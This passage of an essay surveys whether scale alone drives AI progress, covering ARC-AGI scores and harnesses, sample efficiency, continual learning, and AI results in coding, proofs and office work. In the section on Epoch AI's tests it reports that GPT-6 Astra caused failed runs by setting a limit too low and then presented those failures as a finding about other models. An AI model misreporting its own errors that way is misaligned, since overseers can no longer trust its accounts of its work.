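Sutskever, who helped lead the work that made scaling popular, told Patel that models generalize dramatically worse than people. He gave the example of a coding model that introduces a second bug when it fixes the first, then brings back the first when it fixes the second. A teenager, by contrast, can learn to drive in about ten hours. Sutskever expected a machine that learns like a person to arrive in five to twenty years, and thought developing it would take research as well as bigger computers.

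Brooks objects to the basic parts of today's neural networks. Their artificial neurons follow a model that researchers developed between 1943 and 1960, and neuroscientists have learned a great deal about real neurons since. He also argues that LLMs make up legal precedents and, in his own case, library functions because they learn which word is likely to come next rather than facts. But he expects replacements mainly because a model with hundreds of billions of weights takes over a terabyte of storage and billions of dollars to train. That is a good reason to look for something better, but it doesn't show that current networks will fail at any particular task.

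Of the five, only Chollet built a test for his claim and kept making it harder as machines improved.

### The ARC tests

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, since enough practice can produce almost any level of skill at one task. Leaving out some weighting factors, his formula is

intelligence = average over tasks of G/(P + E).

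G is how far a task goes beyond anything the learner has met, P is what the learner knew at the start, and E is the experience the learner needed. If two students reach the same standard in Russian after a year, the one who started from nothing has done better than the one who already spoke Ukrainian. Nobody can calculate the formula exactly because, like Legg and Hutter's measure, it relies on the lengths of the shortest possible programs. Chollet also designed a practical test.

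The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles on colored grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Solvers need only some basic knowledge that young children have, for example that objects hold together and that shapes can be symmetrical. One of the public puzzles includes this pair, where Y is a yellow cell and a dot is a black one:

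```
Y . Y         Y . Y . . . Y . Y
. . .         . . . . . . . . .
. Y .         . Y . . . . . Y .
              . . . . . . . . .
              . . . . . . . . .
              . . . . . . . . .
              . . . Y . Y . . .
              . . . . . . . . .
              . . . . Y . . . .
```

The large grid has nine blocks, one for each cell of the small grid. A block contains a copy of the small grid if its cell is yellow and is empty if its cell is black. The solver must get all 81 cells of the answer right, and with ten colors there are 10⁸¹ possible answers.

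People need about 30 seconds for a typical puzzle, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). For years, these puzzles were very hard for machines. The winner of a 2020 contest with 913 teams solved about 20 percent by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Larger language models barely helped. GPT-4.5 reached only about 10 percent, and The Decoder reports that Chollet used this result as evidence against relying on scale. In his talk *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (2025), Chollet said that large-scale pre-training "has plateaued on true generalization."

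Scores on ARC-AGI-1 rose when systems began to use more computation on each puzzle. In 2024 a contest entry reached 53.5 percent with test-time training, which briefly adjusts a network's weights on the examples in the puzzle it is about to solve. That December a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7 percent, and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computation. In March 2026, models that answer without reasoning first still did poorly on the test.

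The second version, ARC-AGI-2, came out in March 2025. It still uses grids, but a puzzle may combine several rules, apply them in sequence, or use a shape as a symbol for what to do elsewhere. People take about five minutes per puzzle on average. The foundation reports a human score of 100 percent because it kept only puzzles that at least two untrained people had solved, which doesn't mean that any one person solved them all. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the tests, the average person scores 76 percent on the first version and 60 percent on the second.

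In March 2026 the foundation replaced static puzzles with small video games in ARC-AGI-3. The player gets a 64-by-64 grid, a few keys, and the ability to click, but no instructions or stated goal. The player has to experiment to find out what the keys do and what counts as winning. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine things the player learned earlier. The designers ran up to a million random moves on each game to make sure nobody could pass the later levels by luck. They also wrote programs to solve the games, and treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both at half the combined length of two separate programs.

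The score depends on how many moves a player needs. A system gets 100 percent if it completes every level in no more moves than the human baseline, which is the median for the people who completed that level. Chollet's team chose this measure because a system that tries everything will use far more moves than one that works out the rules.

| System | Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup |
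|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (medium) | May 2025 | 53.0% | 3.0% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | – | 37.6% | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | – | – | 0.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 | September 2026 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 | November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

The o3 scores come from *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), which treats anything below 5 percent as noise. Most of the later scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*. The last standard score is from *ARC Prize 2026*, where Faisal (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2 percent on the standard setup, higher than GPT-6.2.

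### Why the scores rose

The two ARC-AGI-3 columns differ so much because of the software around the model, called a harness, which determines what information the model receives and retains from one move to the next. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's surprise that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had settled a long-standing problem in mathematics, did so badly at simple games. 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026) explains that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the old history instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model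 wrote a sixth as much text.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet considered this fair because the settings were available to every customer and OpenAI had not developed them for the test. He rules out setups that contain knowledge about the test's format.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that with reasoning switched off, Astra scored 96.7 percent on the adapted setup and 35.2 percent on the standard one. The gain probably came mostly from a fuller record of the game, since there was little private reasoning to keep. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, pointed out that the widely quoted comparison of Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6's 7.8 percent mixes the two setups. But the title overstates the harness's role. GPT-5.6 reached only 38.3 percent with much the same settings,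 on public games that were easier for it than the hidden ones. On the standard setup alone, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 percent in two months, which must have been due to the model.

Other groups got large gains without changing any model. Nvidia's *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) raised GPT-5.6 Sol from 13.3 to 85.1 percent on the public games with a setup that makes the model predict the result of each batch of moves before making it. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. They ran a stronger model or setting on any game with a score below 80 and kept the better result, which somewhat inflates their 99 percent score. An earlier paper on the same approach, *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of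 Coding Agents* (2026), found that agents could build useful models of the games but were unreliable at exploring and at comparing rival explanations.

As it played, Astra invented a shorthand for its own notes, such as "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" to record where the player is, what it is carrying and which way it faces. This looks much like symbolic AI, except that a neural network chose the symbols and connected them to the game. These systems also build models of small worlds and use them to plan, which bears on LeCun's claim. But the worlds are made of colored squares and follow exact rules, so this is weak evidence about whether an LLM could predict what happens when someone tips a full cup.

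The clearest sign that companies had trained for the earlier tests comes from Google's Gemini 3. The foundation gave it grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or what the numbers stood for. The model's reasoning matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta, as ARC's color code does. A company can have a model write ARC-like puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically, and train on the successes, perhaps millions of times. The foundation believes something like this happened, deliberately or not. In a Fast Company interview quoted in the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, Chollet said he expected the same for ARC-AGI-3, at greater expense.

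Training for one version did not prepare systems well for the next. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* compared seven systems on the first two versions, and all did worse on the second, by between 23 and 77 percent. GPT-5.6 solved 92.5 percent of ARC-AGI-2 but scored 7.8 percent on the standard ARC-AGI-3. Success on the games is harder to explain by practice alone, because the foundation designed each hidden game to be new. But nobody outside the companies knows how many similar games the models had played in training.

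The gains therefore had several sources. Reasoning before answering was a real change of method, and it raised scores on ARC-AGI-1 when pre-training had stopped helping. Part of the ARC-AGI-2 gain came from practice on similar puzzles, and part from systems that repeatedly check and correct their own work. The Decoder reports that one such system, from the company Poetiq, has a model write code for each puzzle, run it and repair it. The rise on ARC-AGI-3 came from better memory between moves and better models, but the companies have not published enough to show how much of the improvement in models came from scale. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, reached 87.2 percent on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.6 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with an open model on modest hardware, and credits many complementary choices rather than any single one. None of this looks like the new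 principle that Brooks hoped for in 2001.

Some very small systems have also done surprisingly well. ARC Prize gave its 2025 paper award to a network with 7 million parameters that gets about 45 percent on ARC-AGI-1, more than four times GPT-4.5's score. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a purely symbolic program that solves 13 percent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a few thousandths of a cent each. These results partly support McCarthy's view that small machines would succeed once people had the right idea. But the designers of both systems knew what kind of puzzle to expect. Case and Danger also adapted their program to rediscover equations from physics and the life sciences, but neither system can handle nearly as wide a range of tasks as an LLM.

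### How much experience people and machines need

Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. The foundation had expected people to stay ahead of machines in this kind of efficiency, and it acknowledged that Astra had reached human parity by its measure. But that measure counts only experience inside the game. Chollet's formula also divides by everything the learner knew or practiced beforehand, which differs enormously between Astra and a human player.

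By age thirteen, a child has heard or read fewer than 100 million words. Alibaba trained Qwen3, an LLM released in 2025, on 36 trillion tokens, or roughly 27 trillion words, which is about 270,000 times as many.

The BabyLM contest, which began in 2023, tests how much a network can learn from about as much language as a child encounters. Entrants train their models on at most 100 million words, roughly what a thirteen-year-old has encountered, and much of the text comes from conversations, speech to children and children's books. One test uses pairs such as "the dogs near the gate bark" and "the dogs near the gate barks" to check whether the model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence. In the first year, the winning entry did better on the contest's tests than models trained on trillions of words. However, it had gone through its text hundreds of times, and a thirteen-year-old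 can do much more with language than use correct grammar. Many teams presented easy sentences first, as parents tend to, but this helped little.

The organizers of the second contest, in 2024, found that entries did better the more compute they used, even though the amount of text was fixed. Extra compute can therefore make up for some missing text. In 2025, Konwoo Kim and colleagues at Stanford estimated how much. They fixed the text at 200 million tokens, assumed unlimited compute, and averaged the predictions of many large networks. The best combination did as well as their standard method would with about five times as much text, which is a useful gain but tiny next to a factor of 270,000.

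Hoffmann's scaling formula from 2022 suggests the same problem. With 100 million words, or about 133 million tokens, the data term is 410.7/(1.33 × 10⁸)^0.28, or about 2.2. Even a network with unlimited parameters would have a loss of about 3.9, compared with 1.9 for Chinchilla. This figure is only a rough guide, because the formula assumes a single pass through the text and was fitted to much larger collections of text. Still, it implies that the known recipe learns poorly from little data, however large the network is.

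Cotra's point that evolution may have supplied part of what people know is an objection to comparing children with networks. The objection is weaker for language, mathematics or programming than for recognizing faces, because those skills are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them in detail. The human genome has about three billion letters, enough to store roughly 750 megabytes. It differs from a chimpanzee's at about 35 million single letters, or some nine megabytes, besides larger insertions and deletions. That is too little to hold much knowledge of the world, but it might be enough to specify a better way of learning. If that is what evolution gave us, the objection supports Sutskever's view that AI researchers have yet to find an idea of this kind.

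LeCun makes a different reply, that children learn mostly by looking. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and he estimates that the eyes send the brain around two million bytes a second, for a total of about 10¹⁴ bytes. That is about as much data as the text used to train a large LLM, though of a different kind. But children born blind learn to talk roughly as well as other children, so sight can't be the main reason that people need so few words.

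A trained LLM can also learn something new very quickly. In 2024 Google gave its Gemini 1.5 model a grammar book, a dictionary and about 400 example sentences for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence online. The model then translated about as well as a person who had studied the same material. So a model that already has enormous experience may need little more to pick up a related skill, which is also true of adults. For that reason, Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* trains a small network from scratch on only about a thousand ARC puzzles. The network scores 44 percent on the first version of ARC and 7 percent on the second. Vakde argues that ARC is still unsolved by that standard.

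### Learning after release

Gemini could use Kalamang only while the book was in its context, the text that a model can process at one time. Learning the language permanently would have required changing the model's weights, and neural networks have long had trouble learning new things that way.

In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to other numbers, and then taught it to add two. As it learned the second set of sums, it quickly lost most of the first. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It happens because the network stores everything it has learned in the same weights, and training adjusts them to reduce the error on the new examples without preserving what the network learned earlier.

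Researchers usually measure forgetting by training a system on several tasks in turn and testing it on the earlier ones. If R(i, j) is the accuracy on task j just after training on task i, and there are T tasks, then

backward transfer = average over j < T of [R(T, j) − R(j, j)].

Suppose a network scores 90 percent on each of three tasks just after learning it, but after learning all three, it scores only 60 percent on the first and 75 percent on the second. Its backward transfer, the average change on the earlier tasks, is (−30 − 15)/2, or −22.5 points. The score would be positive if learning later tasks improved performance on earlier ones, as learning Italian may improve someone's Spanish.

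The oldest remedy for forgetting is to keep mixing in examples of earlier tasks. This works well, but it takes more work as the system has more to remember. In October 2025, Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta tried changing only a few weights. After ordinary training on new facts, their model's score on general questions fell by 89 percent. The drop was 71 percent with a common method that trains a small set of added weights, and 11 percent when they gave the model a large bank of memory slots and updated only those most specific to the new facts. Also in 2025, researchers at MIT found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than training on examples of right answers, because it changes the model's behavior less in teaching the same skill.

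Some companies already update models that are in use. In 2025 the makers of the programming tool Cursor released new versions of its code-suggestion model several times a day, each trained on whether programmers had accepted recent suggestions. The updated model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. This is close to what Sutton asks for, since the model learns from the results of its own actions. But the job is narrow, feedback arrives within seconds, and its users together provide millions of examples a day. A model that had to learn one office's habits from one employee's corrections would have far less to learn from.

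Most of the progress in 2025 and 2026 has come from memory outside the network. Chatbots look up earlier conversations, and agents write notes to themselves. Frieder's system keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs while it plays, and its weights don't change during a game. Alexis Fox and colleagues, who won first place for papers in the 2026 ARC contest, give a model a complete record of what it has seen and done, which it can search with code. Results from the adapted setups on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that better record-keeping can be enough to learn an unfamiliar game as efficiently as a person.

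These games take people about twenty minutes at most, but a job takes months to learn. Patel compared the situation in 2025 to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written notes. Notes work for facts and explicit rules, but much less well for skills that people can't put into words. The model also has to identify a note as relevant before it can use it. As the notes pile up, the model has to read more of them each time without getting any better at using them.

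Changing the weights for every customer would avoid these problems, but a company would have to store a different version of the model for each one, and its safety tests would no longer apply to the version people were using. Companies have instead released new models often. OpenAI released GPT-6, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 within eleven weeks in 2026, so its customers saw steady improvement even though no individual model learned much after release. Frequent releases may work almost as well as continual learning for widely useful skills, but they can't supply knowledge that exists only within one workplace.

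### What result would show that an idea is missing

Low scores on a new test are not enough to show that it measures an ability scale does not supply. Machines did very badly on every version of ARC at first. They took about five years to do well on the first version, about sixteen months on the second, and just over five months on ARC-AGI-3 if the adapted setup counts. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test what it calls the invention gap, the difference between applying known ideas and creating new ones. If models score near zero on it, past experience suggests waiting a year before drawing conclusions. Most people seldom invent anything either, so such a test will measure something other than human-level intelligence unless ordinary people can pass it.

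Stronger evidence would be a score that stayed flat while developers greatly increased the scale of one method. ARC-AGI-1 is the best example so far. Pre-training compute grew enormously between 2019 and early 2025, but models that answered immediately scored hardly any better. After reasoning models arrived, scores rose within months. Chollet was right that something was missing, and researchers found it within about five years, when they began using reinforcement learning to train models to reason. This is a problem for Brooks's guess, because it shows that a missing idea can be years away rather than centuries.

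Sample efficiency could be tested the same way. Researchers would fix the training data at what a teenager has seen and heard, increase compute a thousandfold, and test the model on the full range of a teenager's abilities, not just grammar. If the results leveled off far below a teenager's, more compute would not close the gap. The Stanford estimate suggests they would level off with present methods, but it covers only text prediction.

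A test of continual learning should measure how fast a system improves at a job that nobody could have prepared for. An employer could start a new model and a new employee on the same day, give them the same corrections, and compare how much each had improved after six months. Newer models would probably start out better. If several generations of them still learned no faster on the job, while people kept improving past them, that would be good evidence that AI research is missing an idea. The evidence would be stronger if a change to the learning method then let a much smaller model begin to catch up.

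## AI at work in software, mathematics and office tasks

Brooks wanted to judge machines by whole jobs, and AI now does enough work to make that practical. At least three of the seven capabilities he found missing in 2018 don't require a robot: reading a book, writing or debugging a program, and forming a bond with people. He was most emphatic about programming, and described AI that could read, repair and write code as "not even in the same galaxy."

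### The routine that no AI could read

The few lines of code that Brooks sent to two colleagues reverse a linked list. A linked list is a chain of memory cells in which each cell holds the address of the next, and the last holds a zero to mark the end. To reverse it, the routine walks along the chain and changes each cell to point to the one before. This erases the only record of where the rest of the chain is, so the routine has to copy that address first. A chain of three cells takes three steps:

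| Step | Address copied | Change | Reversed so far | Still to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | nothing | A → B → C |
| 1 | B | A points to nothing | A | B → C |
| 2 | C | B points to A | B → A | C |
| 3 | none, end of list | C points to B | C → B → A | nothing |

The colleague who solved it noticed that one variable served only as temporary storage while two others changed, which suggested a swap.

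Reversing a linked list is a standard programming interview question, so it appears many times in LLMs' training data, and explaining it is no longer much of a test. Brooks also tried a harder example himself, reading an unfamiliar function from the Macintosh program TextEdit. He guaranteed that no AI could work out what he had worked out in a few minutes. He correctly saw that the programmer's comment was misleading, because it described a sort and the function only determines which of two items comes first. But he wrongly concluded that the function favors text encodings with one byte per character. It puts Unicode first, as the comment explains, and most Unicode characters take more than one byte. Experts misread unfamiliar code too, so a fair standard for machines has to allow some errors.

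Brooks expected that once AI could understand code, productivity "would be through the roof." Programmers now use AI widely, but productivity was slow to rise. In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers do 246 tasks, randomly choosing which ones they could use AI for. The developers took 19 percent longer with AI, though they believed it had made them faster.

Newer models help more. In the pilot experiment for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a program that trains a model. Some used Claude Fable 5 and others used Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. The comparison covers only one task, and because both groups used AI, it doesn't show how people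 would have done without it.

### Rewriting programs and repairing them

Bun is a toolkit for running JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, described in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) how Claude translated about 535,000 lines of its code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. Sumner is not a neutral source, because Anthropic, which makes Claude, bought Bun in December 2025.

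GitHub used AI to rewrite the software behind its Copilot coding agent in Rust, producing more than 800,000 lines in about three and a half months. According to Engineer's Codex, in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (November 2026), one engineer led most of the work with support from a team. The engineer estimated that the AI cost about $120,000 and that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

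Rewriting an existing program is a favorable case for AI because the old program shows what the new one should do, and automatic tests can compare the two thousands of times. Deciding what a program should do is a different skill. Even so, a system that understood code as little as Brooks described could not have produced half a million lines that work together.

METR's best-known measurement expresses what AI can do in software as a length of time. Its researchers time skilled people on a range of tasks, give the same tasks to a model, and fit a curve to the model's chance of success:

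p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β controls how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. In March 2025 METR reported that h had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and had reached about an hour. Todd noted in his review of forecasts that by April 2026 AI could complete three-hour software tasks 80 percent of the time. If β is 1, a model with that success rate on three-hour tasks has an h of 12 hours.

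Most software maintenance consists of smaller tasks. For *Agents on Rails*, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) wrote 21 bug reports, security findings and feature requests of the kind that the developers of Writebook, an existing program, might receive. Each model tried each task three times. In September they reported that Claude Fable 5.1 had succeeded in 58 of its 63 attempts, with a median time of 5.4 minutes and a total cost of $75.

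The same model did much worse on code that companies keep private. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) used ten tasks from businesses that had licensed their code, in areas such as billing, taxes and moving customers to a new system. Fable 5.1 had the best result, succeeding in 38.8 percent of attempts, or about 31 of 80. Each company has its own rules for how such things should work, and a model has to infer them from the code. Unfamiliar rules may not explain the whole difference, because the tasks may also have been harder.

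### Examinations and the MIT degree

Slagle's 1961 program, SAINT, solved 84 of 86 calculus problems, most of them from MIT final examinations. It tried the methods that students learn, using rules of thumb to choose the order, and it could only do integration. Brooks used SAINT to warn that examiners write tests for people, who usually know the rest of the course if they can answer a few questions.

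His warning was still useful in 2023, when a group that included MIT researchers reported that GPT-4, with suitable prompting, had correctly answered every question in a sample from MIT's courses in mathematics, electrical engineering and computer science. Three MIT students checked the data and found that some questions were impossible to answer from the information provided, and that the procedure had kept prompting GPT-4 until its answer matched the known one. A more careful study, *Could ChatGPT Get an Engineering Degree?* (Borges and colleagues, 2024), used questions from 50 courses at EPFL, a Swiss technical university. GPT-4 answered about 66 percent correctly on average.

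Current models are far beyond undergraduate level on questions with definite answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98 percent on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest level of a test whose problems can take specialists weeks. LLMs also answer the commonsense questions that Brooks borrowed from Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus as examples of what a reader needs to know, such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt.

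Brooks thought AI would take more than fifty years to earn an MIT degree. He may still be right because of the degree's physical requirements, which include laboratory work and, as he pointed out, a swimming test. His reason for the prediction has held up less well. SAINT's success at calculus didn't help with chemistry or history, but one LLM can now answer university questions in nearly every subject.

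### Proofs found by AI

The open problems that AI solved in 2026 had no known answers to copy, unlike exam questions, where a skeptic can always suspect that a model has seen something similar.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Millennium Prize problems asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can "blow up," with its speed becoming infinite at some point. The official problem statement accepts a blowup under a smooth outside force as a solution, and OpenAI published such a solution on September 8. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, which is about a century of combined running time.

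People disagree about how much of the idea was the agents' own. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI adopted its method after hearing about unpublished work he was doing with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work, and says that what Buckmaster typed into its coding tool over the preceding two months could not have influenced the model. The agents did an enormous amount of work in either case, but if Buckmaster is right, the central idea came from people rather than from the agents. On November 20 Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof of blowup with no outside force, produced with a great deal of help from AI.

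Computers checked these proofs, often using a language called Lean. A proof in Lean must include every step, and a small program confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. People still have to make sure that the formal statement matches the problem they meant to solve. The computer check also can't show where an idea came from, so it doesn't help resolve the dispute over credit.

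AI also played a part in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and it limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spaced. A formula called the logarithmic integral, li(x), estimates how many primes there are up to x. If π(x) is the true number, the hypothesis implies that

|π(x) − li(x)| < √x × ln x/(8π)

for every x above about 2,700, where the π on the right is the usual 3.14. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the estimate can be wrong by at most about 1.1 million.

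These famous results were selected from many attempts. In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model and withdrew three a day later because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch. Mowshowitz wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model solved or made progress on 372 of them (about 9 percent). The Xena Project, a group that promotes computer-checked mathematics, found that about 45 percent of the papers came with proof code.

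People gave more direction in other cases. The mathematician Carlo Pagano guided the team of Google DeepMind agents that proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions in number theory. AI has also done a lot of checking. Hinchcliffe (2026) mentions in *The Looming Labor Cliff* that about 1,000 agents put the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 30 hours. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had begun a five-year project in 2024 to do a large part of the same work.

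Mathematicians wanted correct proofs, so in this work at least, a system that produces them has met the goal, whatever goes on inside it. Proofs alone are weaker evidence about what else the system can do.

### Companions

Brooks asked whether people and robots could have "true empathy for each other," which requires more than people becoming attached to a machine. He compared it with the empathy between dogs and their owners. When they look into each other's eyes, the hormone oxytocin rises in both, which leads to more eye contact. He suspected that people had responded to the robot Kismet in a similar way, but he was "quite sure" that Kismet had no such hormonal response.

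Companion chatbots have shown that people can become attached to AI, though nobody has shown that the chatbots feel anything in return. In experiments by Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School, talking to a companion chatbot relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, users protested so strongly that the company restored it for subscribers within days. Brooks expected physical cues such as eye contact to matter a great deal, but text has been enough for many users. The attachment may not be good for everyone. In a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI with nearly a thousand people, those who used ChatGPT most tended to be lonelier at the end, though lonely people may also have used it more.

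### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people do on a computer. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judged that Claude Fable 5.2 almost met this definition. He still found important areas where it did much worse than people, but thought these gaps were harder to describe because they were no longer simple errors or invented facts.

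Epoch AI looks for such gaps by giving models its own staff's work. Anson Ho, a researcher there, started in February 2026 with tasks from his own job. The best agents failed all of them, and he forecast that this would change by the end of the decade. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) extended the test to more of the organization. According to Mantell and Stewart, the extended test has 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centers, and the design of experiments. Each model gets its own workspace, a Google account and roughly the information a new employee would get, then makes one attempt without human help.

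Epoch AI staff grade the results by hand against the requirements they would apply to an employee. A score of 100 percent means Epoch AI would be willing to hand over the task. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65 percent, and according to Hong and colleagues, any of that work would have been rejected or sent back if a person had submitted it. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even though it was given many examples of Epoch AI's style. In a pilot experiment, Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models.

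The November round covered six models, including newer versions of both leaders. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. Hong found that no model completed even one task to the standard for employees, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, and preferred their own output to better work by people.

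Errors compound across the requirements of a job as they do across the steps of a long task. A model that has an 82 percent chance of meeting each of 20 independent requirements will meet them all in only about 2 percent of attempts. If the chance for each rises to 97 percent, it will meet them all in about 54 percent. A model can therefore improve for a long time without finishing any jobs and then start finishing many. Epoch AI has already removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time and Epoch's staff now partly automate it.

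### Freelance projects

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* covers a much wider range of work. It includes 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, such as architectural plans, animations, product designs and data analysis. The typical project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three reviewers compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good.

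When the test came out in October 2025, the best agent passed on 2.5 percent of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a score of 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. According to Hinchcliffe, Anthropic published a score of 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 that November, compared with 21.3 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8 percent for GPT-6 Astra. On the full set of 240 projects, the rise from 2.5 to 41.3 percent is equivalent to going from 6 projects to 99 in just over a year.

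Some of the early rise came from better conditions. At first each agent could spend up to $30 on a project. By July the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and a second agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. Agents also had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional programs. Under those conditions, Fable 5 still did about twice as well as Opus 4.8.

The failures in July show that poor work can look good until someone examines it. In one project, a client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and had no surface textures. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that American adults can tell pictures by recent image generators from real ones only 54 percent of the time, so the picture might easily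 fool a client, though a builder who opened the 3D file would notice the problem.

The second job Brooks describes, planning a dialysis ward, would involve a lot of this kind of work. In Scale Labs's early results, about 15 percent of failed projects contained inconsistencies, such as a house whose design changed from one view to the next. Floor plans have become visibly more accurate since then. But the test leaves out projects that require talking to the client or waiting months to see whether the work succeeded, and planning a ward would require both.

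The Center for AI Safety also found that METR's measure doesn't work for these projects, since models did no worse on the ones that had taken people longer. AI could finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but it could not transcribe music or test a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly. A model that can handle a 12-hour programming task may still fail at a half-hour task of another kind.

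### Performance and competence in 2026

Brooks's distinction between performance and competence explains some of these gaps. If it applies, a high score should be weaker evidence of a model's other abilities than of a person's. A person who could answer nearly every question on FrontierMath's hardest level would probably notice that an experiment had failed because of its own settings, but Astra did not notice this. In another example, *Fable Falls On Its Face* reports that Claude Fable got an easy question wrong, while a Gemini model answered it correctly and OpenAI's Sol did so on some attempts. A few weeks earlier, Fable had resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a problem from 1939 about when polynomial equations can be reversed.

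Many of these failures could also have other explanations. A model may lack information that an employee would have, such as a company's unwritten rules about billing. Epoch AI gives the models it tests what a new hire would know, but a new hire can also ask questions and revise a first draft. The fairest comparison would be with a new employee's first unaided attempt, which would often fall short of the usual standard too.

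Another explanation is that models are harder to train on some tasks, because nobody can check a chart or an experimental design as reliably as a program can check a proof. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for freelance projects and adjusted it until it agreed overall with human reviewers on older models' work. The judge then passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human reviewers passed 6.3 percent. Developers who used such a judge for training would reward a lot of bad work. If this explanation is right, models are weak where the training signal is poor, and they should improve quickly wherever somebody finds a better one.

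Models also fail many tasks whose results can be checked, so the lack of a good check can't be the whole explanation. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* contains 122 long professional tasks chosen because their results are verifiable, and the best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, passed 45.9 percent of them. Its average score was 77.4 percent, so it often completed most of a task but not all of it. Part of the difficulty may be operating ordinary software. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests this skill, and takes about 40 minutes per task.

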